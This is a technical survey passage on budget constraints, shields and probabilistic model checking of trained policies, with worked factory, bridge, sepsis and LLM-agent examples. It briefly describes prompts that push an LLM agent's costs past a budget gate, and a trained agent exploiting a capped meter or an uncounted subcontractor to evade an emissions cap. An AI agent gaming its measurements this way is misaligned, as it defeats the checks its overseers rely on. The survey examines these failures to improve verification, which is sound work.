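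Ordinary learning algorithms cannot work with infinite numbers, so in practice Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty n. They prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the original problem as n grows, but the solution for any fixed n is approximate. As with the fine for dirty production, a large enough profit can outweigh the penalty.

The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the overrun. Once z is negative, the agent loses n at every step whatever it does, so a factory at 31 tonnes on day 7 has no reason to prefer clean energy for the rest of the period. In a run with a fixed end, the designer must check the balance after the last action, because the formula uses the balance before each action.

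The method changes only the environment, so it works with many standard algorithms, including PPO. If the initial budget varies at random during training, the agent can learn one policy for a range of caps. But the method does not block any actions, so the agent may exceed the budget while it is learning.

### When the budget is only an average

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, combine the remaining budget with a filter on actions. Their agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous. The method first estimates the lowest expected future cost of each action, ignoring the reward, and then allows only actions whose estimated cost fits the current budget.

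In a deterministic environment, the agent can track the exact remaining budget, and the filter then allows exactly the deterministic policies that meet the limit. In a random environment, exact tracking can fail. Suppose a plant's expected total emissions over two days are limited to 5 tonnes, and an action emits 1 tonne today. Tomorrow, the chimney filter fails with probability 0.1, which forces the plant to emit 21 tonnes. Otherwise, the plant needs to emit only 1 tonne. The lowest expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1 = 4 tonnes, so the action is allowed. Exact tracking then leaves a budget of 4 tonnes for tomorrow. If the plant emits all 4 whenever the chimney filter works, its expected total is 1 + 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.7 tonnes, which exceeds the limit.

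Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently. Without discounting, their rule is

new budget = lowest expected cost from the next state + slack

where the slack is the old budget minus the lowest expected cost of the chosen action. In the example, the slack is 1, so the new budget is 22 tonnes if the filter fails and 2 if it holds. The average total is then at most 1 + 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 2 = 5, as required. But a run with a failed filter emits at least 22 tonnes, more than four times the limit. The method guarantees the average reading of a cap, not the hard one. To enforce a hard cap, a shield has to use the worst case, and it would have blocked the action.

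The method's average cost was below the limit in all 38 simulated tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar compared it with four other methods that can adapt to different budgets. Among the methods that met the limit on average, it earned slightly more reward than the next best in two groups of tasks (0.38 against 0.36 and 0.58 against 0.57 on a normalised scale) and much more in a driving simulator (0.69 against 0.42). Individual results varied widely. In one task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been above the limit.

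They also trained a ship's controller on about two years of traffic data from the Singapore Strait. In simulations of the busiest situations, the ship reached its goal 88 percent of the time. It came within 555 metres of another ship in 26 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for the human captains. Three other methods had fewer close encounters but reached the goal in at most 73 percent of cases.

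### Equal shares of what is left

A simpler way to turn a total into daily limits is to divide the remaining budget by the remaining time. Tomashevskiy sets the threshold for each step at

τ = g · (remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

where g is between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy proposes an action that costs more than τ, the shield substitutes a safer one.

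This rule keeps the total within the cap as long as an action below the threshold exists, because no step can use more than what is left. It works without information about what the environment might do later, but it often blocks safe actions. On day 8 with 5 tonnes left, the factory's share is 5/3 ≈ 1.67 tonnes even with g = 1, so the factory is not allowed to make the one dirty unit that the budget shield allows.

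The rule also delays use of the budget. The factory can make thirty units, six of them dirty, by producing at full capacity with dirty energy on two days and clean energy on eight. The budget shield allows the two dirty days at the start, but with equal shares the factory may emit only 3 tonnes on day 1. After eight clean days it has 18 tonnes left, and the threshold reaches the 9 tonnes needed for a dirty day on days 9 and 10. If the authorities issue an alert on day 9, the factory loses the extra profit.

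Tomashevskiy describes the threshold as tightening when the remaining budget shrinks. With g fixed, this happens only after a step uses more than its share of the budget, because only then does the average left for the remaining steps fall. If the factory uses only 1.5 tonnes of its budget on the first day, for example, its threshold rises from 3 to 28.5/9 ≈ 3.17. The tightening during normal operation must therefore come from a change in g.

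In four simulated driving environments, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069 without retraining the policy. The cost was based on distance to other vehicles or the edge of the road. Tomashevskiy reports collisions and distances but not whether each run stayed within its cost budget. The only comparison is with an unshielded policy, so the results do not show whether the changing threshold works better than a fixed one.

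### Cost and carbon gates for language-model agents

Budgets also matter for agents built on language models, which repeatedly call a model and other software to complete a task. The same task can use ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) on one run as on another. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) places a gate before each call. The gate forecasts how many tokens the call will use, adds a safety margin, and admits the call only if the total fits within the remaining budget. It also checks that the call's forecast carbon emissions do not exceed a ceiling, but adds no margin to that forecast.

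The gate sets the margin from past forecasting errors. With 99 recorded errors and an accepted risk of δ = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it exceeds this margin with probability at most 0.05, whatever the distribution of errors. The gate therefore admits a call that exceeds the remaining token budget with probability at most δ.

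This guarantee applies to one call at a time. Over 200 admitted calls, the theorem allows up to ten breaches on average. Besanson also proves a bound for a whole run, but it assumes that errors don't have heavy tails, which he says real data do not support. For single calls, a margin based on the normal distribution covered about 92 percent of costs instead of the intended 95 when tested on token counts from real ChatGPT conversations. The margin based on past errors was within half a percentage point of its target. The software uses the normal distribution by default and offers the more accurate margin as an option.

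Besanson compares the gate with a cost penalty, under which the agent makes a call if the call's value exceeds λ times its cost. With λ tuned so that average spending matched the budget, the agent went over budget in 91.5 percent of simulated runs. With the gate, the agent never went over budget and used 99.9 percent of it.

Like a fixed price per tonne, such a penalty ignores how much of the budget the agent has already used, so some overruns are unavoidable. If use varied symmetrically around the budget, only about half the runs would exceed it. The much higher figure suggests either that the tuning left the average slightly too high or that a few runs with very low use pulled the average down. A penalty tuned to a lower target would have caused fewer overruns but left more of the budget unused. The experiment supports the case for tracking the budget, but the exact percentage is weak evidence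 about penalties in general.

The gate checks only whether the next call fits the budget, so it doesn't reserve money for finishing the task. This matters because later calls tend to cost more. In Besanson's simulation, the agent resends everything so far with each call, so the prompt starts at 200 tokens and grows by 120 with each call. The last five of ten calls account for 70 percent of the prompt tokens. With the budget set to a quarter of normal use, the gate admitted 90 percent of the calls, but only 49 percent of the tasks were complete when the money ran out. Besanson intends to add a cost forecast for whole plans, which would let the gate reject a task if the budget can't cover all of it.

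No language model ran in any of these experiments. Besanson simulated the costs or replayed token counts from logs, and postponed a live test with 50 tasks. He estimated carbon emissions by multiplying tokens by a fixed amount of energy and by the carbon intensity of the power supply. He had 24 hours of data for each of two real power grids, Italy's and California's. The reported token savings of about half came mainly from shortening prompts. In those runs the budget was generous and the gate rejected nothing.

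An attacker can also make the forecast too low. Prompts that made the model write far more than usual passed the gate every time and cost 3.8 times the forecast's upper estimate. When the attacker misstated which model would run, the cost was five times the estimate. These differences appear in the system's log, but only after the agent has spent the money.

### Caps that no policy can keep

All these methods need an achievable cap. For the budget shield, this is easy to check before the period starts, because the cap is achievable exactly when N₁₀ is at most 30 tonnes in the start state. If the factory owes three units a day, N₁₀ is 15 tonnes with clean energy. A cap of 12 tonnes would be impossible to meet, since it covers only 24 of the 30 units.

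Rare events can also make a cap impossible to guarantee. Suppose the supply of clean energy may fail on any day. In the worst case, the factory uses dirty energy for all ten days and emits 90 tonnes if it makes three units a day, or exactly 30 if it makes one. If its contract requires two units a day, it cannot guarantee the cap, even if failures are so rare that it would almost always keep within it. The owner can either settle for limiting the probability of exceeding the cap or change the contract.

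Other methods deal with impossible budgets less clearly. Brahmanage and Kumar assume that the budget covers the lowest expected cost, and Tomashevskiy assumes that some action always has a low enough cost. With the infinite penalty in *Sauté RL*, every policy with a positive chance of an overrun is equally bad, so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies when the cap is impossible. When a task's budget runs out, *Green SARC* passes the task to a person or a simple fixed procedure. That works for an office task but may be too slow for a plant that cannot stop.

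If production must continue, the recursion still gives a sensible fallback, the policy that achieves N₁₀, which limits the worst-case overrun to N₁₀ − 30 tonnes. For two units a day with an unreliable clean supply, N₁₀ is 60, so the overrun is at most 30 tonnes, and it is smaller whenever clean energy is available.

### Budgets that renew

If the factory receives a new 30-tonne budget every ten days, the counter returns to zero at the end of each period. The automaton then also has to track the day, which gives at most 62 × 10 = 620 states. A shield for an endless run must also account for later periods, by preventing the factory from postponing so many orders that it cannot stay within the next period's cap.

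Fixed periods leave a loophole. The factory can emit 30 tonnes in the last four days of one period and another 30 in the first four days of the next, for a total of 60 tonnes in eight days, without breaking the rule. The agent may well learn to do something similar, because unused budget expires when the period ends.

A rolling cap closes the loophole by limiting every ten consecutive days to 30 tonnes. But the automaton must store the factory's emissions for each of the last nine days, because the oldest day's amount drops out of the window each day. With seven possible amounts a day, there are up to 7⁹, or about 40 million, combinations.

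A simpler solution is to keep fixed periods and halve the cap to 15 tonnes. Any ten consecutive days overlap at most two periods, so their total can never exceed 30 tonnes. The factory can still run at full capacity, but only with clean energy.

Some permits may let a plant carry unused budget forward. Without a limit on savings, the factory's balance could grow indefinitely, and no finite automaton could track it. If the factory may carry over at most 30 tonnes, its balance never exceeds 60 tonnes, and a counter in half-tonne steps needs only 121 values and an "exceeded" state.

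## Computing the chance that a trained policy breaks a rule or a budget

A trained policy may still break a rule, because a large profit can outweigh a penalty and some shields allow a small risk. The owner of the factory will want to know how often this happens before using a policy. Testing easily misses rare failures. If a policy breaks a rule in one run out of 10,000, then 1,000 test runs have a 90 percent chance of showing no violation. Given a model of the environment, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of a violation.

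### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, there are no choices left in the MDP. The policy determines the action in each state, and the model gives the probabilities of the next state. What remains is a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities but no actions. If the policy π takes action π(x) in product state x, the chain has the probabilities

P_π(x, x′) = P(x, π(x), x′)

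This is the induced Markov chain. A program can build it without opening up the neural network:

1. Begin with the start state.
2. Give the network the state's features and record the action it chooses.
3. Look up which states can follow that action, and add them to the chain with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until there are none left.

The chain includes only the states that the policy can reach. The search can also stop at any state where the outcome is already settled, such as one where the automaton is in "violated".

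COOL-MC, a program that connects trained policies to a model checker, builds the chain this way and passes it to Storm, an open-source model checker. The user has to write the environment in PRISM's modelling language. Each command in this language contains an action, the condition under which the action is available, and the possible changes with their probabilities. COOL-MC accepts only memoryless policies, so the state has to include any alert in force or remaining budget.

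### Solving for the probability of a violation

Suppose a trained policy follows the alert rule except when an urgent order arrives, which it always fills with dirty energy. Urgent orders arrive on 5 percent of days. It is evening, and an alert is in force. Let x be the probability that the factory breaks the rule before the next all-clear.

The all-clear comes in the morning with probability 0.2. Otherwise, either an urgent order arrives and the factory breaks the rule, or the day passes safely and the situation in the evening is the same as before. This gives

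x = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × x)

The solution is x = 1/6, so the policy's chance of breaking the rule before the alert ends is more than three times its one-in-twenty chance of going wrong on a given day.

A larger chain has one such equation for every state:

- p(x) = 1 if x is bad
- p(x) = 0 if no bad state is reachable from x
- p(x) = Σ P_π(x, x′) p(x′) otherwise

The second line is necessary because a state that only leads back to itself would satisfy the third with any value of p.

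Model checkers usually solve these equations by value iteration. They start with 0 for every state that is not bad and apply the equations repeatedly. In the example, x becomes 0.04, then 0.070, then 0.094, and approaches 0.167. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that PRISM and Storm both use this method by default, and warns that the usual rule of stopping once the values barely change can give results that are far off.

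Suppose that each day nothing happens with probability 0.999999, and otherwise the run ends in a violation or in safety with equal probability. The true probability of a violation is 0.5, but the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000005. A program that stops when the change is below one in a million would report that the policy is almost perfectly safe.

One remedy is to calculate a second set of values that starts at 1 and decreases, so the true value always lies between the two sets. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this technique, called interval iteration. After one step of the example, the interval runs from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995, which shows that the calculation is far from finished. *Sound Value Iteration* obtains its bounds with less computation, from the probability that a run is still undecided after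 k steps.

The required precision also affects the computed probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports a probability of 0.631 with Storm's default precision of one in a million, and 0.582 with a looser precision of 0.1.

### Asking for a probability in PCTL

PCTL, the logic that SC2 uses for its requirements, can also specify a probability to calculate. The formula P≤0.05(F violated) requires the probability of ever breaking the rule to be at most 5 percent. If the bound is replaced with a question mark, giving P=?(F violated), the model checker returns the probability, which can then be compared with any bound.

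| Query | Probability that |
|---|---|
| P=?(F violated) | the factory ever breaks the rule |
| P=?(F≤10 violated) | it breaks the rule within ten steps |
| P=?(¬clear U violated) | it breaks the rule before the next all-clear |

For the policy with urgent orders, the third query gives the 1/6 calculated above. The first gives 1, because alerts and urgent orders keep coming and the factory will eventually break the rule. Almost any recurring risk becomes a certainty over an endless run, so a query with a time limit is often more useful.

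### Comparing the policy with the best and the worst

A model checker can also analyze the whole MDP without fixing a policy. The equations then take a minimum or maximum over the actions, like the equation that shields use for the lowest achievable risk. The results, P_min and P_max, are the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy can achieve.

In the alert example, P_min is 0, because the factory can always use clean energy. P_max is 0.8, because a factory that uses dirty energy the next morning breaks the rule unless the all-clear comes first. The trained policy's 0.167 chance of breaking the rule is therefore entirely avoidable. If P_max had been below the owner's limit, this policy would not have needed checking, because every policy would have been acceptable. Training could not have produced an acceptable policy if P_min had been above the limit.

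Volk and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of check on *First Orchard*, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A die decides most moves, and the players choose only when it shows a basket. The model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.631. Storm can apply this policy to the MDP and check the resulting chain for another property, such as whether the players pick all the cherries in time. They do so with probability 0.773 under this policy and 0.912 under a policy aimed at the cherries.

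Checking the whole MDP also produces an optimal policy, but the MDP can be far too large to build even when the chain for a single policy is small enough. A network that works from features may handle situations outside the model, while the model checker's policy covers only the model's states.

### Three questions about a budget

For a budget, the owner may want to know the expected total, the probability of staying within a given cap, or the smallest cap that the policy meets with a given probability (a quantile). *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) brought quantiles into model checking, which had mostly dealt with probabilities and averages.

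Suppose a policy emits 3 tonnes with probability 0.7 and 6 tonnes with probability 0.3 on each of two days, independently.

| Total | How it comes about | Probability | Probability of this total or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tonnes | 3 + 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 9 tonnes | 3 + 6 or 6 + 3 | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 12 tonnes | 6 + 6 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 |

The expected total is 2 × 3.9 = 7.8 tonnes. This is below a cap of 9 tonnes, but the policy still exceeds that cap with probability 0.09. The smallest cap it meets with probability at least 0.9 is 9 tonnes, and the smallest it meets with probability at least 0.95 is 12 tonnes.

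The policy with the lowest average is not always the one most likely to stay within a cap. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) describes a traveller who does not want to be late and may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. For example, if walking always takes 30 minutes and the bus takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 otherwise, the bus averages 20 minutes. Someone who must arrive within 35 minutes should still walk, because the bus would make them late one time in five.

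The best action can also depend on how much of the budget is already spent. In *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hahn and Hartmanns (2016) give an example in which a policy is certain to reach its goal if it can keep repeating one action, at a cost of 1 per try. With a budget of 1, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 0.4, and the policy has to switch to another action if its first try fails.

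### Solving one cost level at a time

The expected total is easy to calculate because it takes only one equation per state. The traditional way to calculate the probability of exceeding a cap is to add a budget counter to the model and find the probability of reaching a state where the counter is above the cap. Adding the counter multiplies the number of states.

Another way is to leave the model as it is and solve it repeatedly, once for each budget. Let F_b(x) be the probability that the emissions from state x to the end of the period are at most b, and let c(x, x′) be the emissions on the way from x to x′. Then

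- F_b(x) = 0 if b is negative
- F_b(x) = 1 if the period is over and b is at least 0
- F_b(x) = Σ P_π(x, x′) F_{b − c(x, x′)}(x′) otherwise

Each level b depends only on itself and lower levels, so the program can start at level 0 and work upwards. It gives the following values for the two-day policy.

| Budget b | One day left | Two days left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49 |
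| 9 | 1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1 |

The last column gives the probability that each cap holds. To find the smallest cap that holds with probability at least 0.9, the program can stop at the first level whose value reaches 0.9.

Hahn and Hartmanns present three algorithms that avoid the counter, one of which follows this pattern. They emphasise that calculating the probability for a cap b also gives the probabilities for all smaller caps without extra computation. Memory that was previously only enough to compute the average is then enough to compute the whole distribution.

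The saving is mainly in memory, because the number of levels to calculate still grows with the cap. The amount saved depends on how much the factory can emit in a day. The maximum is 9 tonnes, so with levels half a tonne apart, the program needs the previous 18 levels to calculate the next one. The saving is modest for a cap of 30 tonnes, which has 61 levels, but large for a cap of 1,000 tonnes, which has 2,001. Hahn and Hartmanns split large costs into steps of 1, which adds intermediate states to the model.

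Storm uses a similar method. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) reports that Storm runs a series of analyses on the small model and can handle several resources at once, such as time and energy. In *First Orchard*, Volk and colleagues use Storm to plot the probability of winning within k rounds for every k from 0 to 40.

### How hard budget questions are

Haase and Kiefer study the "cost problem". The input is a model with whole-number costs, a condition on the total cost such as "at most B", and a probability τ. The task is to decide whether the total meets the condition with probability at least τ or, in an MDP, whether some policy achieves this. They assume that every run eventually reaches a target state where costs stop accumulating.

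| Model | Without loops | With loops |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain (a fixed policy) | PP-complete | in PSPACE and PosSLP-hard |
| MDP (looking for the best policy) | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time program says yes with probability at least one half when the correct answer is yes, and with probability below one half when it is no. PP includes all of NP and probably much harder problems too. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP is the class that can be solved in at most exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. EXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

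PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Computing the final number directly can be impractical, because repeated squaring soon produces numbers with too many digits to write down.

The chance is hard to compute even for a chain without loops, because there are so many possible sums. Suppose a plant emits either a known amount or nothing on each of 40 days, with equal probability. The chance of staying within the cap is the number of subsets of the 40 amounts whose total is within the cap, divided by the number of all subsets, 2⁴⁰ or about a trillion. Haase and Kiefer's proof starts from a counting problem of this kind.

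These results measure the input by its number of digits. The calculation is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the cap itself, so it is quick for small caps such as the factory's 60 half-tonne steps. With a forty-digit cap, neither a counter nor a level-by-level calculation would finish in any practical amount of time. Expected totals don't have this problem, because linear programming finds the lowest possible one in polynomial time.

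Quantiles are about as hard as the cost problem, because binary search can find the smallest cap with a small number of yes-or-no questions. The search needs a starting cap that is certain to be large enough. Haase and Kiefer prove that

B = k_max · ⌈|Q| · (−ln(1 − τ) / p_min^|Q| + 1)⌉

is always sufficient, where k_max is the largest single cost, |Q| the number of states and p_min the smallest probability in the model. For the two-day policy, with three states (two days and the end) and τ = 0.9, this gives 1,554 tonnes. The true answer is 9, but the search needs only about 11 questions to get there.

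### Three bridges and a shared budget

Three studies by Dennis Gross in 2026 use COOL-MC to check neural-network policies. The first, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), models the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent) and starts at 7 or better. Every year, the agent chooses for each bridge between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The bridges share a budget of 10 units that renews every four years, and unspent money expires.

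Gross trained one network with PPO for 10,000 episodes. The agent earned up to 1 point for each year without a failure, and less if it spent more. The whole MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The table compares the trained policy with the best value that Storm found for any policy.

| Event within 20 years | Trained policy | Best possible | States in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
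| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0% | 27,856 |
| A bridge falls to 2 or lower | 11.9% | 0% | 13,766 |
| A bridge is in poor condition | 36.2% | 0% | 5,174 |
| The budget is exactly 0 | about 1 in 850,000 | 0 | 27,033 |

The chain's size varies by query because the search stops as soon as the event has happened. The largest chain took less than a minute to build and check.

At least one policy is certain to keep all three bridges standing on the same budget, so the 3.55 percent is due to a flaw in the trained policy, not the tight budget. The figure applies only to this network, and another training run could produce a better or worse policy. Gross also made up the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so the figure is weak evidence about real bridges.

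In the model, an action is unavailable if it costs more than the remaining budget. If the network chooses an unavailable action, the simulator replaces it with the first available one in alphabetical order, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. So no policy can exceed the budget in this model, but the bridges get no maintenance in a year when the policy chooses an action that is over budget.

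This makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. Gross takes it as a sign of cautious spending, but the query counts only states in which exactly nothing is left. The network's most common choice, minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third, costs 4 units. After two years of this, 2 units remain, so the budget is not "empty" but cannot cover the same choice again. The probability that the network ever chooses something it cannot afford would have shown more directly whether it plans its spending well.

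The chain can also show how the policy responds to altered inputs. Gross changed the year given to the network so that it always fell in the last four years of the plan, while the bridges aged as before. The probability of a failure rose from 3.55 to 7.5 percent. The network had apparently learned to save on maintenance near the end of the plan, because failures after year 20 carry no penalty.

### Treatment policies for sepsis

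Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a public benchmark that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. The benchmark has 717 states, almost all of them groups of patients in similar condition, and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure.

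Checking the whole MDP gave a survival probability of 0.8751 under the best policy and 0.633 under the worst. An until query gave 0.467 as the highest probability of surviving without ever entering a state of severe organ failure. Under every policy, the probability of reaching such a state is at least 0.443.

Gross then trained a network to imitate Storm's optimal policy and continued with PPO, using a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished policy reached 0.8751, the best possible value, which is unsurprising because Storm had supplied the optimal actions throughout training. The induced chain still had all 717 states, but 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

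Further queries on the chain showed that, under the policy, about 22 percent of patients survive without any treatment, 54 percent at some point get the maximum dose of fluid without the other drugs, and 10 percent at some point get the maximum dose of both.

Of the 47 measurements the network receives for each state, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important in 93.4 percent of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose without responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, where each state always has the same 47 values, so a network can act optimally by using any input that tells the states apart. In real patients, the last dose and the patient's condition may not be related in the same way. The survival probability alone would not have revealed this weakness.

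### Policies written by a language model

The third study, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), involves no reinforcement learning. A language model writes all the weights of a small neural network as numbers. It receives the environment in the PRISM language, the requirement in PCTL and a short description. If the network's actions differ from a list of optimal actions computed by Storm, the language model receives the mistakes and edits the weights. COOL-MC then checks whether the network meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the language model receives the computed probability and examples of the network's decisions, then tries again.

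Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments with 17, 8,560 and 14,551 states: an icy grid, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, and a simple stock market. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability at the first attempt, before the language models had seen any corrections. (Gross accepted results up to 0.0001 below the optimum to allow for Storm's numerical error.)

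Gross then checked the six taxi networks on three jobs without changing them. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have shown this because it ends when the second job is done.

A harder requirement for the taxi was to keep a fuel reserve:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

The taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 of its 10 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement. In one run, the first network already met it with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states on the list. Correcting the network against the list raised that share to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0.

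The accuracy figure weights every state equally, including those the taxi never visits. The first network made nearly all its mistakes in such states, so they did no harm. The corrected network was wrong in at most about 110 states, but the taxi could no longer complete both jobs without breaking the fuel rule. COOL-MC detected the failure, and one more round of edits brought the probability of success back to 1.

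## What a favourable model-checking verdict assumes

Suppose a model checker reports that the factory's policy never breaks the alert rule and never emits more than 30 tonnes in ten days. To conclude that the real factory will keep both rules, its owner also has to accept five premises:

1. The model matches the world.
2. The labels are true.
3. The formula says what its author meant.
4. The policy in the check is the policy that runs the factory.
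5. The computation finishes with a correct answer.

If the computation never finishes, the owner at least knows there is no verdict. The other four premises can fail without any sign in the model checker's output.

### The model matches the world

A model checker takes the transition probabilities as given. Gross contrasts the exact survival probabilities in his sepsis study with earlier statistical estimates from patient data, which have some inherent variance. But the transition probabilities in his model also come from patient data. The model has 717 × 25 = 17,925 combinations of state and action and is based on about 17,000 patient records, or about one patient per combination, although each patient contributes several steps. The computed survival probabilities do not include the uncertainty in these estimated transition probabilities. In the bridge study, the transition probabilities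 do not come from data.

Small errors in a model can have large effects over many steps. Suppose a chimney filter has a daily failure probability of 0.0001 in the model but 0.0011 in reality, and one failure is enough to break the cap. If the daily failure probability is p, the chance of at least one failure in T days is 1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Period | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1% | 1.1% |
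| 1 year | 3.6% | 33.1% |
| 10 years | 30.6% | 98.2% |

The error in the daily probability is only 0.001, but after a year the two results are 29.5 percentage points apart.

There is a general limit to this growth. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side with the same random numbers. If their distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in every state, the two runs can be made to stay together at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability of any event within T steps then differs by at most

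1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001 and T = 365, this is 30.6 percentage points, so the filter example is close to the worst case.

The simulation lemma is the corresponding result for discounted rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that older versions of the lemma overestimate how errors compound and are uninformative when the discount factor is close to 1. It replaces them with a bound that cannot be improved. Even the best bound, however, cannot guarantee accurate predictions from a poor model. With ε = 0.01, the formula above allows a difference of 97 percentage points after a year.

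For endless runs, the model has to be even more accurate. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that sufficiently similar MDPs have similar probabilities of reaching a given state, but they may have to be very close. If the filter never fails in the model but actually has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day, the probability that it ever fails is 0 in the model and 1 in reality.

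One reply is to replace each probability with an interval and assume the worst case within it, as robust shields do. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, extend this approach to all LTL formulas and derive probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples. The approach treats each unknown probability separately, so the intervals can be wider than necessary. In the factory, the chance of an alert is the same in all 54 states, so data from one state is also evidence about the others. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) takes account of such dependencies. The resulting models are harder to solve, so the paper uses simplified versions that are still sound. It reports much tighter estimates than interval methods on standard benchmarks.

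These methods can handle wrong numbers in a model, but not events the model leaves out. If the model omits a failure of the clean-energy supply, for example, widening the intervals will not add it. The samples also have to come from conditions like those in which the policy will run.

### The labels are true

The emission counter adds up meter readings, which can differ from the tonnes of CO2 emitted. Suppose the meter cannot register more than 6 tonnes a day. If three dirty units emit 9 tonnes a day, the meter shows 6, so after five days the factory has emitted 45 tonnes but the counter shows 30. The formula holds on this run, and a model checker that takes its labels from the meter correctly reports that the policy satisfies it.

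Training makes such faults more dangerous. With this meter, the third dirty unit of the day brings in profit without using the budget, so an agent that maximises profit under the cap will learn to make it whenever it can, even if it has no concept of cheating. Random errors in a meter may partly cancel out, but an agent that earns more when the reading is too low will seek out those situations.

The bridge study has a similar weakness. Gross assumes that the inspection ratings are correct, although he cites evidence that trained inspectors can differ by several points on the ten-point scale when they rate the same component, and that routine inspections often miss internal corrosion. A model with uncertain ratings would need data on inspection accuracy, which rarely exist for real bridges. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about cameras. A shield that keeps the agent out of states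 marked "collision" cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

The best reply is to include the meter in the model. The state then includes both the true emissions and the reading. The policy receives only the reading, but the formula refers to the true emissions. The model checker can compute how often true emissions exceed 30 tonnes, provided someone knows how the meter fails. If an independent test shows that true emissions are never more than 10 percent above the reading, capping the reading at 27.2 tonnes keeps true emissions below 30 tonnes, because 27.2 × 1.1 = 29.92. Comparing the readings with the factory's fuel purchases would also expose a meter that stops at 6 tonnes.

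Gross describes another useful test, which replaces the exact values of one of the policy's inputs with coarse groups, leaves the rest of the model unchanged and recalculates the probability of a violation. If the probability rises sharply, the policy's safety depends on precise measurements of that input.

### The formula says what its author meant

A formula can be true because it never applies. Suppose the authorities issue separate alerts for the north and the south of the region, but never both on the same day. The permit forbids dirty production after alerts "in the north and the south". Someone who translates this word for word might write

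G((north ∧ south) → (¬dirty W clear))

The condition before the arrow is never true, so every policy satisfies the formula, including one that uses dirty energy every day. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The formula should have contained "or". A simple test for vacuous satisfaction is to replace the part after the arrow with "false". If the formula still holds, the condition is never true in the model.

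A formula can also leave out part of the problem. Suppose a subcontractor offers to make units for 4 each with dirty energy, emitting 3 tonnes per unit, and the cap counts only emissions from the factory's own chimney. The cheapest ways to make thirty units in ten days are then:

| | Own dirty units | Own clean units | Subcontracted units | Cost | Counted emissions | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
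| Without the subcontractor | 6 | 24 | 0 | 132 | 30 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| With the subcontractor | 10 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 30 tonnes | 90 tonnes |

The factory meets its cap exactly in both cases, but total emissions in the second are as high as they would be without a cap. The problem is the choice of what to count, since the meter is accurate and the policy satisfies the formula.

Published work also contains translation mistakes. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, formalise a shop's refund policy for a customer-service agent built on a language model. A refund must go to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card" in the customer's account. The printed formula, which they call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer.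 The shop's own software may still catch a false card.

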